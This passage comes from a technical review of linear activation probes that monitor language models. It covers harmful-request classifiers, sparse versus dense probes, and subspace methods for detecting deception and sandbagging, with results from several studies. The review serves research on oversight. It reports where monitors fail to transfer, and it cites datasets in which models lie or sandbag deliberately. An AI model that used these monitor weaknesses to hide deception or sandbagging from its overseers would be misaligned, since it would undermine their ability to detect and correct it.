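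The EMA probe needed strong regularisation. Cunningham and colleagues set the L2 penalty to 10,000 for probes trained on averages, compared with 100 for last-token probes. A probe trained on averages but applied to single tokens receives much more variable inputs than it was trained on, and a weaker penalty can cause numerical problems.

This may have contributed to the EMA probe's poor performance in the Gemini study, where Kramár and colleagues trained it with settings tuned for larger, non-linear probes. They report that their linear probe also had a much lower median AUROC than ordinary logistic regression on academic datasets (0.814 compared with 0.944). Their version of the EMA probe also smooths raw scores instead of probabilities, which gives extreme tokens more influence. The false positive rate of 13.55% may therefore be higher than that of a well-fitted EMA probe.

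The mismatch between training and testing remains a weakness of the design. Sadeghi and Becker also fitted directions to average activations and then scored each text by its highest-scoring token. In their tests on truthfulness and sentiment, this never beat using the last token for both fitting and scoring.

### Smoothing and weighting during training

Anthropic's later study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduces this mismatch by using smoothed token scores in training as well. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens at each position:

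z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})/16

The loss then compares the exchange's label y with the smoothed score at every position, and gives each position a softmax weight:

loss = Σ_t a_t × cross-entropy(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Each position has its own loss, and a softmax with temperature τ = 1 determines how much each loss counts. Softmax pooling instead combines the scores first and then computes a single loss for the text.

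Suppose an exchange has four positions with smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight, with these results:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

With softmax weights, the low scores at the start of the harmful exchange barely lower the pooled score. In the harmless exchange, three low scores no longer offset one high score, so the response could be stopped if one high score at any point is enough to stop it.

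When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because the average requires storing only one number between tokens. Training and testing therefore still differ slightly, but both average over short stretches of text.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information from a model. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. A probe using activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Removing either the smoothing or the softmax weights made the probe worse, and removing both gave the highest attack success rate. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also did worse. A loss based on the highest probability up to each position did worse too, perhaps because only one position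 then receives a gradient.

These results don't show how the probe would perform on a million tokens, because the researchers cut all test exchanges to 20,000 tokens. The best window length may also differ on other tasks, since 16 tokens worked best for one kind of harmful content and one model.

Anthropic's full system can tolerate some false alarms from the probe because a second classifier rechecks what it flags. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. A MultiMax probe that flags 8% of long harmless prompts might be acceptable in that role. However, the longest prompts also take the most compute for a second language model to recheck, so flagging 8% of them adds more compute than flagging 8% of shorter prompts.

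*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) modifies the training method further. It keeps the sliding windows but replaces the softmax weights with a rule based on the K highest-scoring windows, so that several windows have to support a prediction. This should reduce false alarms caused by a single suspicious phrase. However, the probe could miss a harmful request short enough to affect only a few windows, and a long harmless prompt still has many chances to produce K high-scoring windows by accident.

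## Do sparse probes generalise better than dense ones?

In direct comparisons on language models, sparse probes have mostly transferred to new kinds of text no better than dense ones, and sometimes worse. A sparse probe bases its score on a few features and gives the rest zero weight, while a dense probe gives nearly every feature some weight. One might expect sparse probes to do better because a probe with fewer features has fewer chances to pick up accidental cues, and because a person can read through a short list of features and remove any that look irrelevant.

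### How the two penalties treat small weights

For a probe with weights w₁ to w_D, training with each penalty minimises

L2: average loss + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_D²)

L1: average loss + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_D|)

A single weight is enough to show the difference. Suppose the loss is ½(w − a)², so the best value without a penalty is a. With the L2 penalty, the best value is a/(1 + λ), which is closer to zero but never reaches it. With the L1 penalty, the best value is λ closer to zero than a, or exactly zero if a is already within λ of zero. These are the results for λ = 1:

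| Best weight without a penalty | With L2 | With L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

The L1 penalty produces sparse probes, and the L2 penalty generally doesn't, because their slopes differ near zero. The L2 penalty has a slope of λw, so shrinking a weight that is already small barely reduces the penalty. The L1 penalty has a slope of λ however small the weight is. In logistic regression, an L1-penalised weight therefore stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would lower the loss at a rate greater than λ.

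### Two nearly identical features

Suppose features A and B always have the same value, and their weights in the probe must add up to 1. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, because the absolute values sum to 1 in both cases. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the L2 penalty favours an even split.

Real features are rarely identical, and then tiny differences decide the outcome. Suppose that A happens to be 1% more useful than B in one training sample, while B is 1% more useful in another. Here are the cheapest weights that make the same total contribution:

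| Training sample | L1 weights (A, B) | L2 weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly more useful | 1, 0 | 0.505, 0.500 |
| B slightly more useful | 0, 1 | 0.500, 0.505 |

The L1 probe switches completely from one feature to the other, while the L2 probe hardly changes. This makes no difference to detection as long as A and B continue to match. But suppose A responds to a topic in any language and B only in English. On French texts, an L1 probe that selected A still works and one that selected B fails, whereas the L2 probe loses about half of the two features' combined contribution either way. English training texts don't indicate which feature is the better choice.

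### Neurons, activation entries and SAE features

Researchers use "sparse" for probes that select from three different kinds of feature:

| Feature | Example | Number available | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, the units inside each layer's feedforward block | All layers of Gemma 3 4B | 348,160 | 4 to 10 |
| Entries of the activation | Last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | Varies with λ |
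| Sparse autoencoder features | One layer of Gemma-2-9B | About 16,000 to 1 million | 16 or 128 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that re-expresses an activation as a few active features out of many. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and sets the result to zero if it falls below a threshold:

f_i = threshold(e_i·x + c_i)

Researchers train the SAE to approximately rebuild the activation from the few features that remain above zero. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms.

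A probe that is sparse in one kind of feature is usually dense in another. Each SAE feature depends on thousands of activation entries, so a probe with 16 SAE features may still use every entry. The L1 penalty on a given direction also depends on the choice of coordinates. The weight vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but if the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the same direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), with an L1 norm of 1.41. Its L2 norm stays the same. A short list of activation entries is therefore only meaningful if the individual entries are meaningful, and there is little reason to expect them to be.

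### Do sparse probes choose the same entries on different tasks?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They used seven datasets, including general trivia, biology questions and mathematical word problems. The main experiments used the last-layer activation of Qwen 2.5 7B at the token that ends the answer. They trained one L1 probe and one L2 probe on each dataset, choosing λ separately for each.

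The L1 probes did about as well as the L2 probes on the task they were trained on, even though they discarded many of the entries. However, probes for different tasks kept mostly different entries. The overlap was below 15% for most pairs of tasks, but above 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ), two collections of general-knowledge questions. L2 probes transferred well between these two tasks but poorly between most others.

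Azizian and colleagues conclude that a model has no single direction for the truth of its answers. The low overlap between L1 probes is weak evidence for this, because retraining an L1 probe on another sample of the same task might also change which entries it keeps. The overlap percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many entries each probe keeps. Two probes that each kept a random quarter of the entries would share about 14% of the entries kept by either.

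The directions of the L2 probes are better evidence, since L2 weights are more stable. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks and above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Probes also transferred better between tasks with more similar directions (correlation 0.59). The title's "orthogonal" is still too strong for a similarity approaching 0.5, since two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

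The published transfer results are for L2 probes only. They show that dense probes for correctness often fail on new tasks, but they don't show whether sparse probes would fail less often.

### The instability of supposed hallucination neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, directly measured the instability of L1 selection while checking an earlier claim that a small set of neurons is responsible for a model's false answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from Gemma 3 4B and kept only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. They then calculated how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output and trained an L1 probe on these values.

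The probes detected false answers with very few neurons. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, eight neurons gave an AUROC of 0.974. But the selection was far from unique, since 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Cavus and colleagues point out that statisticians have long known that L1 chooses arbitrarily among correlated variables, and that this motivated the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties.

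They also retrained each probe on five random resamples of its training data. They compared the selected neurons using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average index was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open, a version of NQ. If two probes each select ten neurons, an index of 0.47 means they share about six. When the researchers used an L2 penalty instead and took the same number of top-weighted neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection reappeared.

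These figures provide the kind of baseline that the study of activation entries lacks. Between datasets, the Jaccard index was 0.29 for TriviaQA and BioASQ, 0.08 for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and 0 for BioASQ and NQ-Open. The overlap between datasets was lower than between resamples of a single dataset, so instability doesn't seem to explain all of the difference.

The sparse probes nevertheless transferred between datasets, including the two that had no selected neurons in common. These are the AUROCs:

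| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though a probe trained on BioASQ used entirely different neurons. This is possible because many neurons carry similar information. Low overlap between the neurons two probes use is therefore poor evidence that the probes detect different things.

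Probes that did well on their own dataset didn't always transfer well. The BioASQ probe had the highest AUROC on its own dataset and the lowest on the other two. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on true and false answers) was about 0.50 on both of those, so its original threshold did no better than chance there. The NQ-Open probe's score on its own dataset also varied between runs, from 0.702 in this comparison to 0.628 in another, which Cavus and colleagues attribute to variation in the L1 selection. They don't report how well L2 probes transfer between the datasets, so the table shows that sparse probes can transfer but not whether they transfer better than dense ones.

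### SAE probes with scarce data, wrong labels and new texts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest direct comparison of sparse and dense probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 classification datasets, on subjects ranging from the gender of historical figures to the correctness of answers to science questions, and trained probes on the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B. For the sparse probe, they selected the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features whose averages differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The five dense alternatives included logistic regression with an L2 penalty and a small neural network.

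Most of the tests simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation AUROC. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test AUROC. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUROC would have been slightly lower than without that option.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no average benefit at any of 20 training set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, although SAE probes should be more useful when data is scarce, because dense probes then overfit most easily. They also found no average benefit when one class made up as little as 5% of the examples. To test label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random and compared one SAE probe directly with L2 logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

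CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, contained real labelling mistakes. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of a sample of its labels. On those disputed sentences, a probe on a single SAE feature agreed with the vote most often, followed by the 128-feature SAE probe and then the dense probe. A probe with one feature has little capacity to fit wrong labels. Over all the sentences, however, the three probes had about the same accuracy, so the single-feature probe must have done worse than the others on the correctly labelled sentences.

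The researchers tested the probes under distribution shift, using altered versions of eight datasets. They translated some texts, changed the form of names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used existing harder versions of two language tests. The SAE probes often did worse than L2 logistic regression.

A readable feature can make transfer worse. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English texts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but didn't indicate this limit.

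Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether removing irrelevant features helps. They warned a language model about the coming shift and had it rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the new texts by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for another task, but did not help on a third. These gains were small compared with the losses caused by the shift. On the French texts, the lowest-ranked feature, described as relating to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight, at 0.648.

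Readable features revealed a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. The most useful features responded to punctuation, and the AI texts turned out to end more often with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. But the dense probe revealed the same flaw when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at which tokens scored highest.

### Separating sparsity from pooling

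An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but it used a different pooling rule. It took the maximum over all tokens of each feature for the SAE probe, and of each activation entry for the dense probe. PoolBench suggests that max-pooling activation entries works poorly, so the dense probe was a weak baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues examined the effect of pooling on 60 of their datasets. A last-token SAE probe beat the dense methods on only 2.2% of datasets, but a max-pooled SAE probe beat the last-token dense probe on 19.6%. When they added a dense attention probe and used validation data to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of each kind of probe, the share of datasets where the SAE probe won fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent benefit of sparsity therefore came from letting the SAE probe use all the tokens while the dense probe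 used only one. On a hate speech dataset, replacing last-token pooling with attention raised the dense probe's AUROC from 0.722 to 0.812.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) separated the two factors more carefully. They trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) had about 512,000 features, with an average of 64 active per token. For the main SAE probe, they took each feature's maximum over the tokens, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression.

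They also tested versions that changed only the features or only the pooling rule:

| Input to the probe | Last token | Max over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activation entries | Reference | No better, or worse |
| SAE features | Worse than with the max, except on sentiment | Generally better than the reference, except on sentiment with little data |

SAE features generally needed max pooling to do well, but max pooling didn't help with activation entries, so the benefit came from combining SAE features with max pooling. If a feature responds to threats, for example, a high maximum is evidence that there is a threat somewhere in the text. The maximum of a single activation entry has no such interpretation. Sentiment was an exception, with the last token being the best choice, as in the earlier results on film reviews.

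In a further test, Tillman and Mossing removed the sparsity of the features themselves by pooling the values e_i·x + c_i before the threshold set most of them to zero. The max-pooled probe worked equally well. This is unsurprising because applying the threshold never reverses the order of two values, so taking the maximum before or after it gives the same result. After max-pooling, the threshold only removes features that never become active anywhere in the text.

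Without the threshold, each feature is an ordinary linear score, and the method takes the maximum over tokens along many fixed directions. MultiMax is similar, but learns a few directions from the labels. The SAE may therefore help because of its directions rather than the zeros in its output. The choice between L1 and L2 penalties didn't seem to matter either, since Tillman and Mossing saw no difference in performance.

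Sparsity may still matter. The directions come from an SAE trained to be sparse, and the probe still selects 1,000 of them. For harassment, ten features were nearly enough with plenty of training data. Replacing the SAE's directions with random ones would show how much its training contributes.

The advantage on familiar text didn't carry over reliably to new text. Tillman and Mossing tested the harassment and violence probes under two shifts, from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. In two of the four cases, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse on the new texts than a last-token dense probe that had matched it on familiar ones. It did particularly poorly on other languages. The test sets were small, with 149 examples of harassment and 222 of violence before the researchers divided them by language or format. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google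 DeepMind also found that SAE probes did worse than dense ones at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompts.

### Where sparse features have done better

Some evidence does favour sparse probes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for personal information, such as names and addresses, transferred from artificial to real data much better than other probes. In this kind of shift, a dense probe could easily learn the style of the artificial texts. But Goodfire is an interpretability company, so an independent replication would be valuable.

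*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers using SAE features were more accurate on new kinds of images than those using the original features. The paper suggests that training the SAE on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may have made the classes easier to learn. If so, some of the gain may come from that extra training rather than from sparsity.

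*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both dense probes and SAEs can fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. The problem arises when a model represents more concepts than its activation has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a probe has to detect the first. Every training text contains the second concept and either the first or the third, but not both. The probe that separates these two combinations by the widest margin gives them scores of 1.5 and −1.5. A text with the first and third concepts scores 0, so the probe can't classify it, even though another direction would have worked for all three combinations.

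The paper's alternative, sparse coding, searches for the smallest set of concepts that could explain each activation. This recovers the concepts in the paper's toy example, where even an SAE trained with the correct answers fails. The disadvantage for monitoring is that the search has to be repeated for every activation, whereas a linear probe only needs one weighted sum.

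## Does confining a probe to a few directions help it transfer?

Confining a probe to a few directions can help it transfer, but only if the choice of directions is based on something other than the original training labels. The usual method is to project each activation onto a small subspace and fit the probe to the resulting coordinates. The subspace's directions can be any linear combination of activation entries, whereas an L1 penalty selects from a fixed list of features.

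### How projection restricts the weights

Let u₁ to u_k be directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let m be the average training activation. Projection replaces an activation x with k coordinates:

c_i = u_i·(x − m)

A linear probe on these coordinates has the score

z = a₁c₁ + … + a_k c_k + b = (a₁u₁ + … + a_k u_k)·x + constant

This is still an ordinary linear probe on x, but its weight vector has to be a combination of the k chosen directions. With k = 15, training sets 15 weights instead of, say, 4,096, so the probe is much less able to fit incidental features of the training texts. The drawback is that any part of x outside the subspace spanned by those directions has no effect on the score.

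Researchers often choose the directions by principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction along which the training activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the earlier ones. PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard a direction that separates the classes well. Suppose one direction encodes topic, with a standard deviation of 10, and another encodes honesty, averaging 1 for honest texts and −1 for deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. A probe on the honesty direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. The first principal component is the topic direction, so a probe confined to it would have an AUROC of 0.5 if both classes cover the same topics.

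An L2 penalty has a milder effect than keeping only the top components. It shrinks the weights on low-variance components the most, but doesn't set them to zero. In linear regression, it multiplies the weight on a component with variance s² by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, a component with a variance of 100 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 1%.

### Choosing components with labels from the new data

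*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested whether a better subspace could improve a deception probe that transfers badly to out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The probe used layer-15 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over each response. The training data were 231 role-playing responses, 172 deceptive and 59 honest. One of the three test datasets contains reports by a simulated stock trader who may have used an insider tip, and another contains the trader's answers when asked to confirm that it didn't use one. The third covers sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task.

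They kept the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations and searched for a useful subset. The search started with no components. At each step it tried adding every remaining one, fitted a probe on the role-playing data, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on the new dataset. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. These are the results for the two datasets where the ordinary probe did worst:

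| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components from the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search closed most of the gap to a probe trained on the new dataset, but it used that dataset's labels. Yoo and Skapars selected components on four-fifths of the examples and tested on the held-out fifth. Anyone with those labels could train a probe on them directly and do slightly better, so Yoo and Skapars treat the result as an upper bound. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, and taking the components with the most variance worked as well as the search.

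The search could also succeed without finding anything that the two kinds of deception share. Suppose 20 components each independently separate the new dataset's classes by half a standard deviation, and a probe trained on the role-playing data gives them weights of equal size but random sign. About ten of the signs will be correct by chance, and a search that keeps only those ten components reaches an AUROC of about 0.87. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would show how much of the observed gain comes from selecting signs that are correct by chance.

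The searches on the full datasets picked 13, 7 and 15 components, and only five appeared in more than one list. Random lists of those lengths would share about four. A deception subspace common to all three datasets should produce a larger overlap, so the selections give some reason to doubt that these components contain one.

### Choosing components with a language model judge

Yoo and Skapars also selected components without using any data from the new datasets. For each of the 100 components, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with low ratings for surface cues and task-specific wording. They did this twice. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 both times.

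A probe on these 19 components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. Its gains were 78% and 25% of those from the label-guided search. The 19 components with the most variance did worse on both datasets, so reducing the number of directions doesn't explain the gains. Ranking components by the role-playing probe's own weights produced a probe that transferred about as well as the one with all directions.

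This is better evidence for subspace selection than the search is, because the judge had no labels from the new data. However, the ratings were not very consistent. The judge gave component 4 a 6 for a contrast between denying and admitting something, but gave component 7 a 3 for almost the same contrast, citing its reliance on surface cues such as an explicit "No". The judge had mentioned similar cues in its explanation for component 4. The result also comes from one model and one small training set, and the probe was still far from usable on sandbagging despite the gain.

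### Truth and polarity

A subspace can also come from a theory about why probes fail. Earlier researchers had found that a probe trained to recognise true affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", fails on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement about topic i as

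x ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ_i is the topic's average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Moving along the general truth direction, t_G, leads from false statements towards true ones, whether or not they are negated. Moving along t_P does so only for affirmative statements. For negated ones it leads the opposite way, towards the false statements.

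In this model, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore learns a direction close to t_G + t_P. Along that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero and the probe can't separate negated statements at all.

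Bürger and colleagues' solution has four steps:

1. Estimate t_G by least squares from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Fit a logistic regression that separates affirmative from negated statements, which gives a polarity direction.
3. Replace each activation with its two coordinates along t_G and the polarity direction.
4. Fit a logistic regression for truth on those two numbers.

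The polarity coordinate lets the probe use a different threshold for negated statements. They trained on simple factual statements, using the last token's activation in LLaMA3-8B, and tested on topics left out of training and on lies that the model told in role-playing scenarios:

| Probe | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-playing lies |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all directions | 94.6% | 79% |
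| Truth and polarity | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of class means | 92.2% | 90.5% |

Projection made no real difference on statements that resembled the training data, but it helped a lot on the role-playing lies. That test had only 104 replies, so the 3.3-point gap between the last two probes amounts to about three replies. The 15-point gap to logistic regression is more convincing, although logistic regression's score varied by about 8 points between training runs.

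Bürger and colleagues also removed t_G and t_P from the activations and trained a new probe on statements about cities. It still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. An unrestricted probe can therefore rely on topic-specific features that work well in training.

### The difference of class means

The difference-of-means probe, also called a mass-mean probe, takes its weights directly from the average activations of the two classes:

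w = μ₁ − μ₀

A difference-of-means probe is one of the most restricted probes possible, even though its direction can point anywhere in the activation space. Once the researcher has the average activations of the two classes, μ₁ and μ₀, only a threshold is left to fit. Logistic regression approaches the same direction under an extremely strong L2 penalty. As the penalty strength λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every training text gets a probability near 0.5. If each class has the same number of texts, the best weights are then approximately (μ₁ − μ₀)/(4λ), which is a scaled-down version of the difference between the averages.

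The restriction explains why this probe did nearly as well as the truth-and-polarity probe. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the two t_P terms cancel and μ₁ − μ₀ equals 2t_G. The balanced training data already gave the general direction, and the polarity coordinate mainly adjusted the threshold.

A difference-of-means probe can't use one feature to cancel noise in another. Suppose feature 1 is a signal of 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, and feature 2 contains only exactly the same noise on each text. The class means differ only in feature 1, so the difference-of-means probe uses only that feature and has an AUROC of 0.76. Logistic regression can subtract feature 2 and separate the classes perfectly. If the two features have independent noise on new texts, subtracting feature 2 adds noise instead, and the AUROC of logistic regression falls to 0.69,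 while that of the difference of means stays at 0.76.

Empirical results are mixed. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, the difference of means did much better than logistic regression on role-playing lies but slightly worse on new topics. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared both methods across several kinds of true and false statements and chose logistic regression because it transferred better.

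### Iterative null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) removes directions instead of keeping them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed it to erase information such as gender from word vectors. Each round trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the unwanted property, then removes the part of every vector that lies along w:

x ← x − [(w·x)/(w·w)] w

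For example, if w = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The old classifier now gives every vector the same score. The next round trains a new classifier on what remains, and its direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The process stops when no linear classifier does better than guessing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In Ravfogel and colleagues' test, a linear classifier could initially separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85%, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

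*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the difference of class means in one step gave comparable protection against linear classifiers. This works because both classes then have the same average, so moving a logistic regression's weights away from zero gives no first-order reduction in training loss. Since the loss is convex, zero weights are optimal. Removal takes away all the linear evidence in the training data, but the difference of means isn't necessarily the best detector, because scoring along it may leave in noise that another probe would cancel.

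INLP can also show how many directions carry a property. Ying and colleagues trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B on all the kinds of truth they studied, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds, ethical statements and lies told to please a user. They then removed the probe's direction, trained a new probe, and repeated these steps. The first five directions each worked well on every kind. After removing these and other shared directions, they found directions that worked on one kind and were near chance on the rest. A model can therefore have both general and specific truth directions, and a probe trained on one kind of statement may combine them.

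A few rounds of INLP restrict a detector very little, because removing ten directions from 4,096 still leaves 4,086 for the next probe. *Caught in the Act* (2025) applied INLP to deception probes, and a later study compared the method with the other restricted probes.

### Four probes on four kinds of lie

That later comparison comes from Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on a set of honest and deceptive responses, supplemented by 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested on four parts of an existing benchmark called Liars' Bench. In these, the model may lie about being human or an AI, about whether it knows a user's gender, in its answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, or about whether it knows how to do something dangerous. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at a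 layer two-thirds of the way through the model:

| Probe | Human or AI | User's gender | Hazardous questions | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Truth and polarity | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| INLP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Difference of means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

None of the restrictions fixed the failures. The truth-and-polarity probe and logistic regression both averaged about 0.47 across all four tests and two layers. Moustafa and colleagues describe the truth-and-polarity probe as the clearest improvement among the structured probes, particularly on the gender test. But on a second model, Gemma-2-27B, it scored 0.46 on that test, compared with 0.51 for logistic regression. The researchers ran no significance tests, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

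Unlike the methods in the other rows, INLP removes evidence of deception, so Moustafa and colleagues treat its score as a measure of how much evidence remains. They conclude that deception is spread over more than a few directions.

On the dangerous-knowledge test, all four probes mostly ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents fabrication and false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the training lies contained more elaborate claims, so a short "I don't know" scored as honest. Under either explanation, confining the probe to fewer directions won't help if lies still score as more honest along the remaining directions.

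A separate probe trained on half of each test dataset scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the other half, which suggests that the model's activations contain usable evidence. However, this probe used activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The averaged response activations that the four probes used may not contain the same evidence.

### How many directions does deception need?

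Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, concludes that a single direction captures only 60% to 80% of the deception signal. The experiment used four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, which answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to give a false answer. Kumar fitted probes to different numbers of principal components of the last token's activation:

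| Components kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| No projection | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The "60% to 80%" figures are AUROCs, for which guessing gives 0.5, so they aren't shares of a signal. The probe in the last row also scores each text along a single direction, w, and its AUROC is almost perfect, so the first row shows only that the direction of greatest variance predicts deception poorly. The table also shows that, on familiar text, projecting onto five components chosen by variance lowers AUROC by up to 0.09, while projecting onto 50 barely lowers it.

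Kumar's transfer tests are better evidence against one universal direction. On the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-playing deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. For the two larger models, retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the target data did not improve average transfer.

Kumar also tested whether the training data were too narrow by instructing the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate speech or sarcasm. Probes trained on plain answers fell to an average of 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probes averaged 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model.

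The improvement from varied styles was smaller than it appears from these figures. In the second experiment, the probes trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.916 and 0.921 on the four unseen styles. For the 27B model, most of the rise from 0.485 apparently came from Kumar's choice of a different layer. Adding styles therefore raised AUROC by about 0.06 on each model, which is still worthwhile because it removes about three-quarters of the shortfall from a perfect score.

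It is less clear whether the probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie, and the probe flagged these answers just as reliably as the false ones. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the instruction to deceive. The styled answers used the same kind of instruction and questions from the same set, so the test shows that varied training helps with new styles, but it doesn't show whether this training helps with new kinds of deception.

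### Wrong directions or narrow data?

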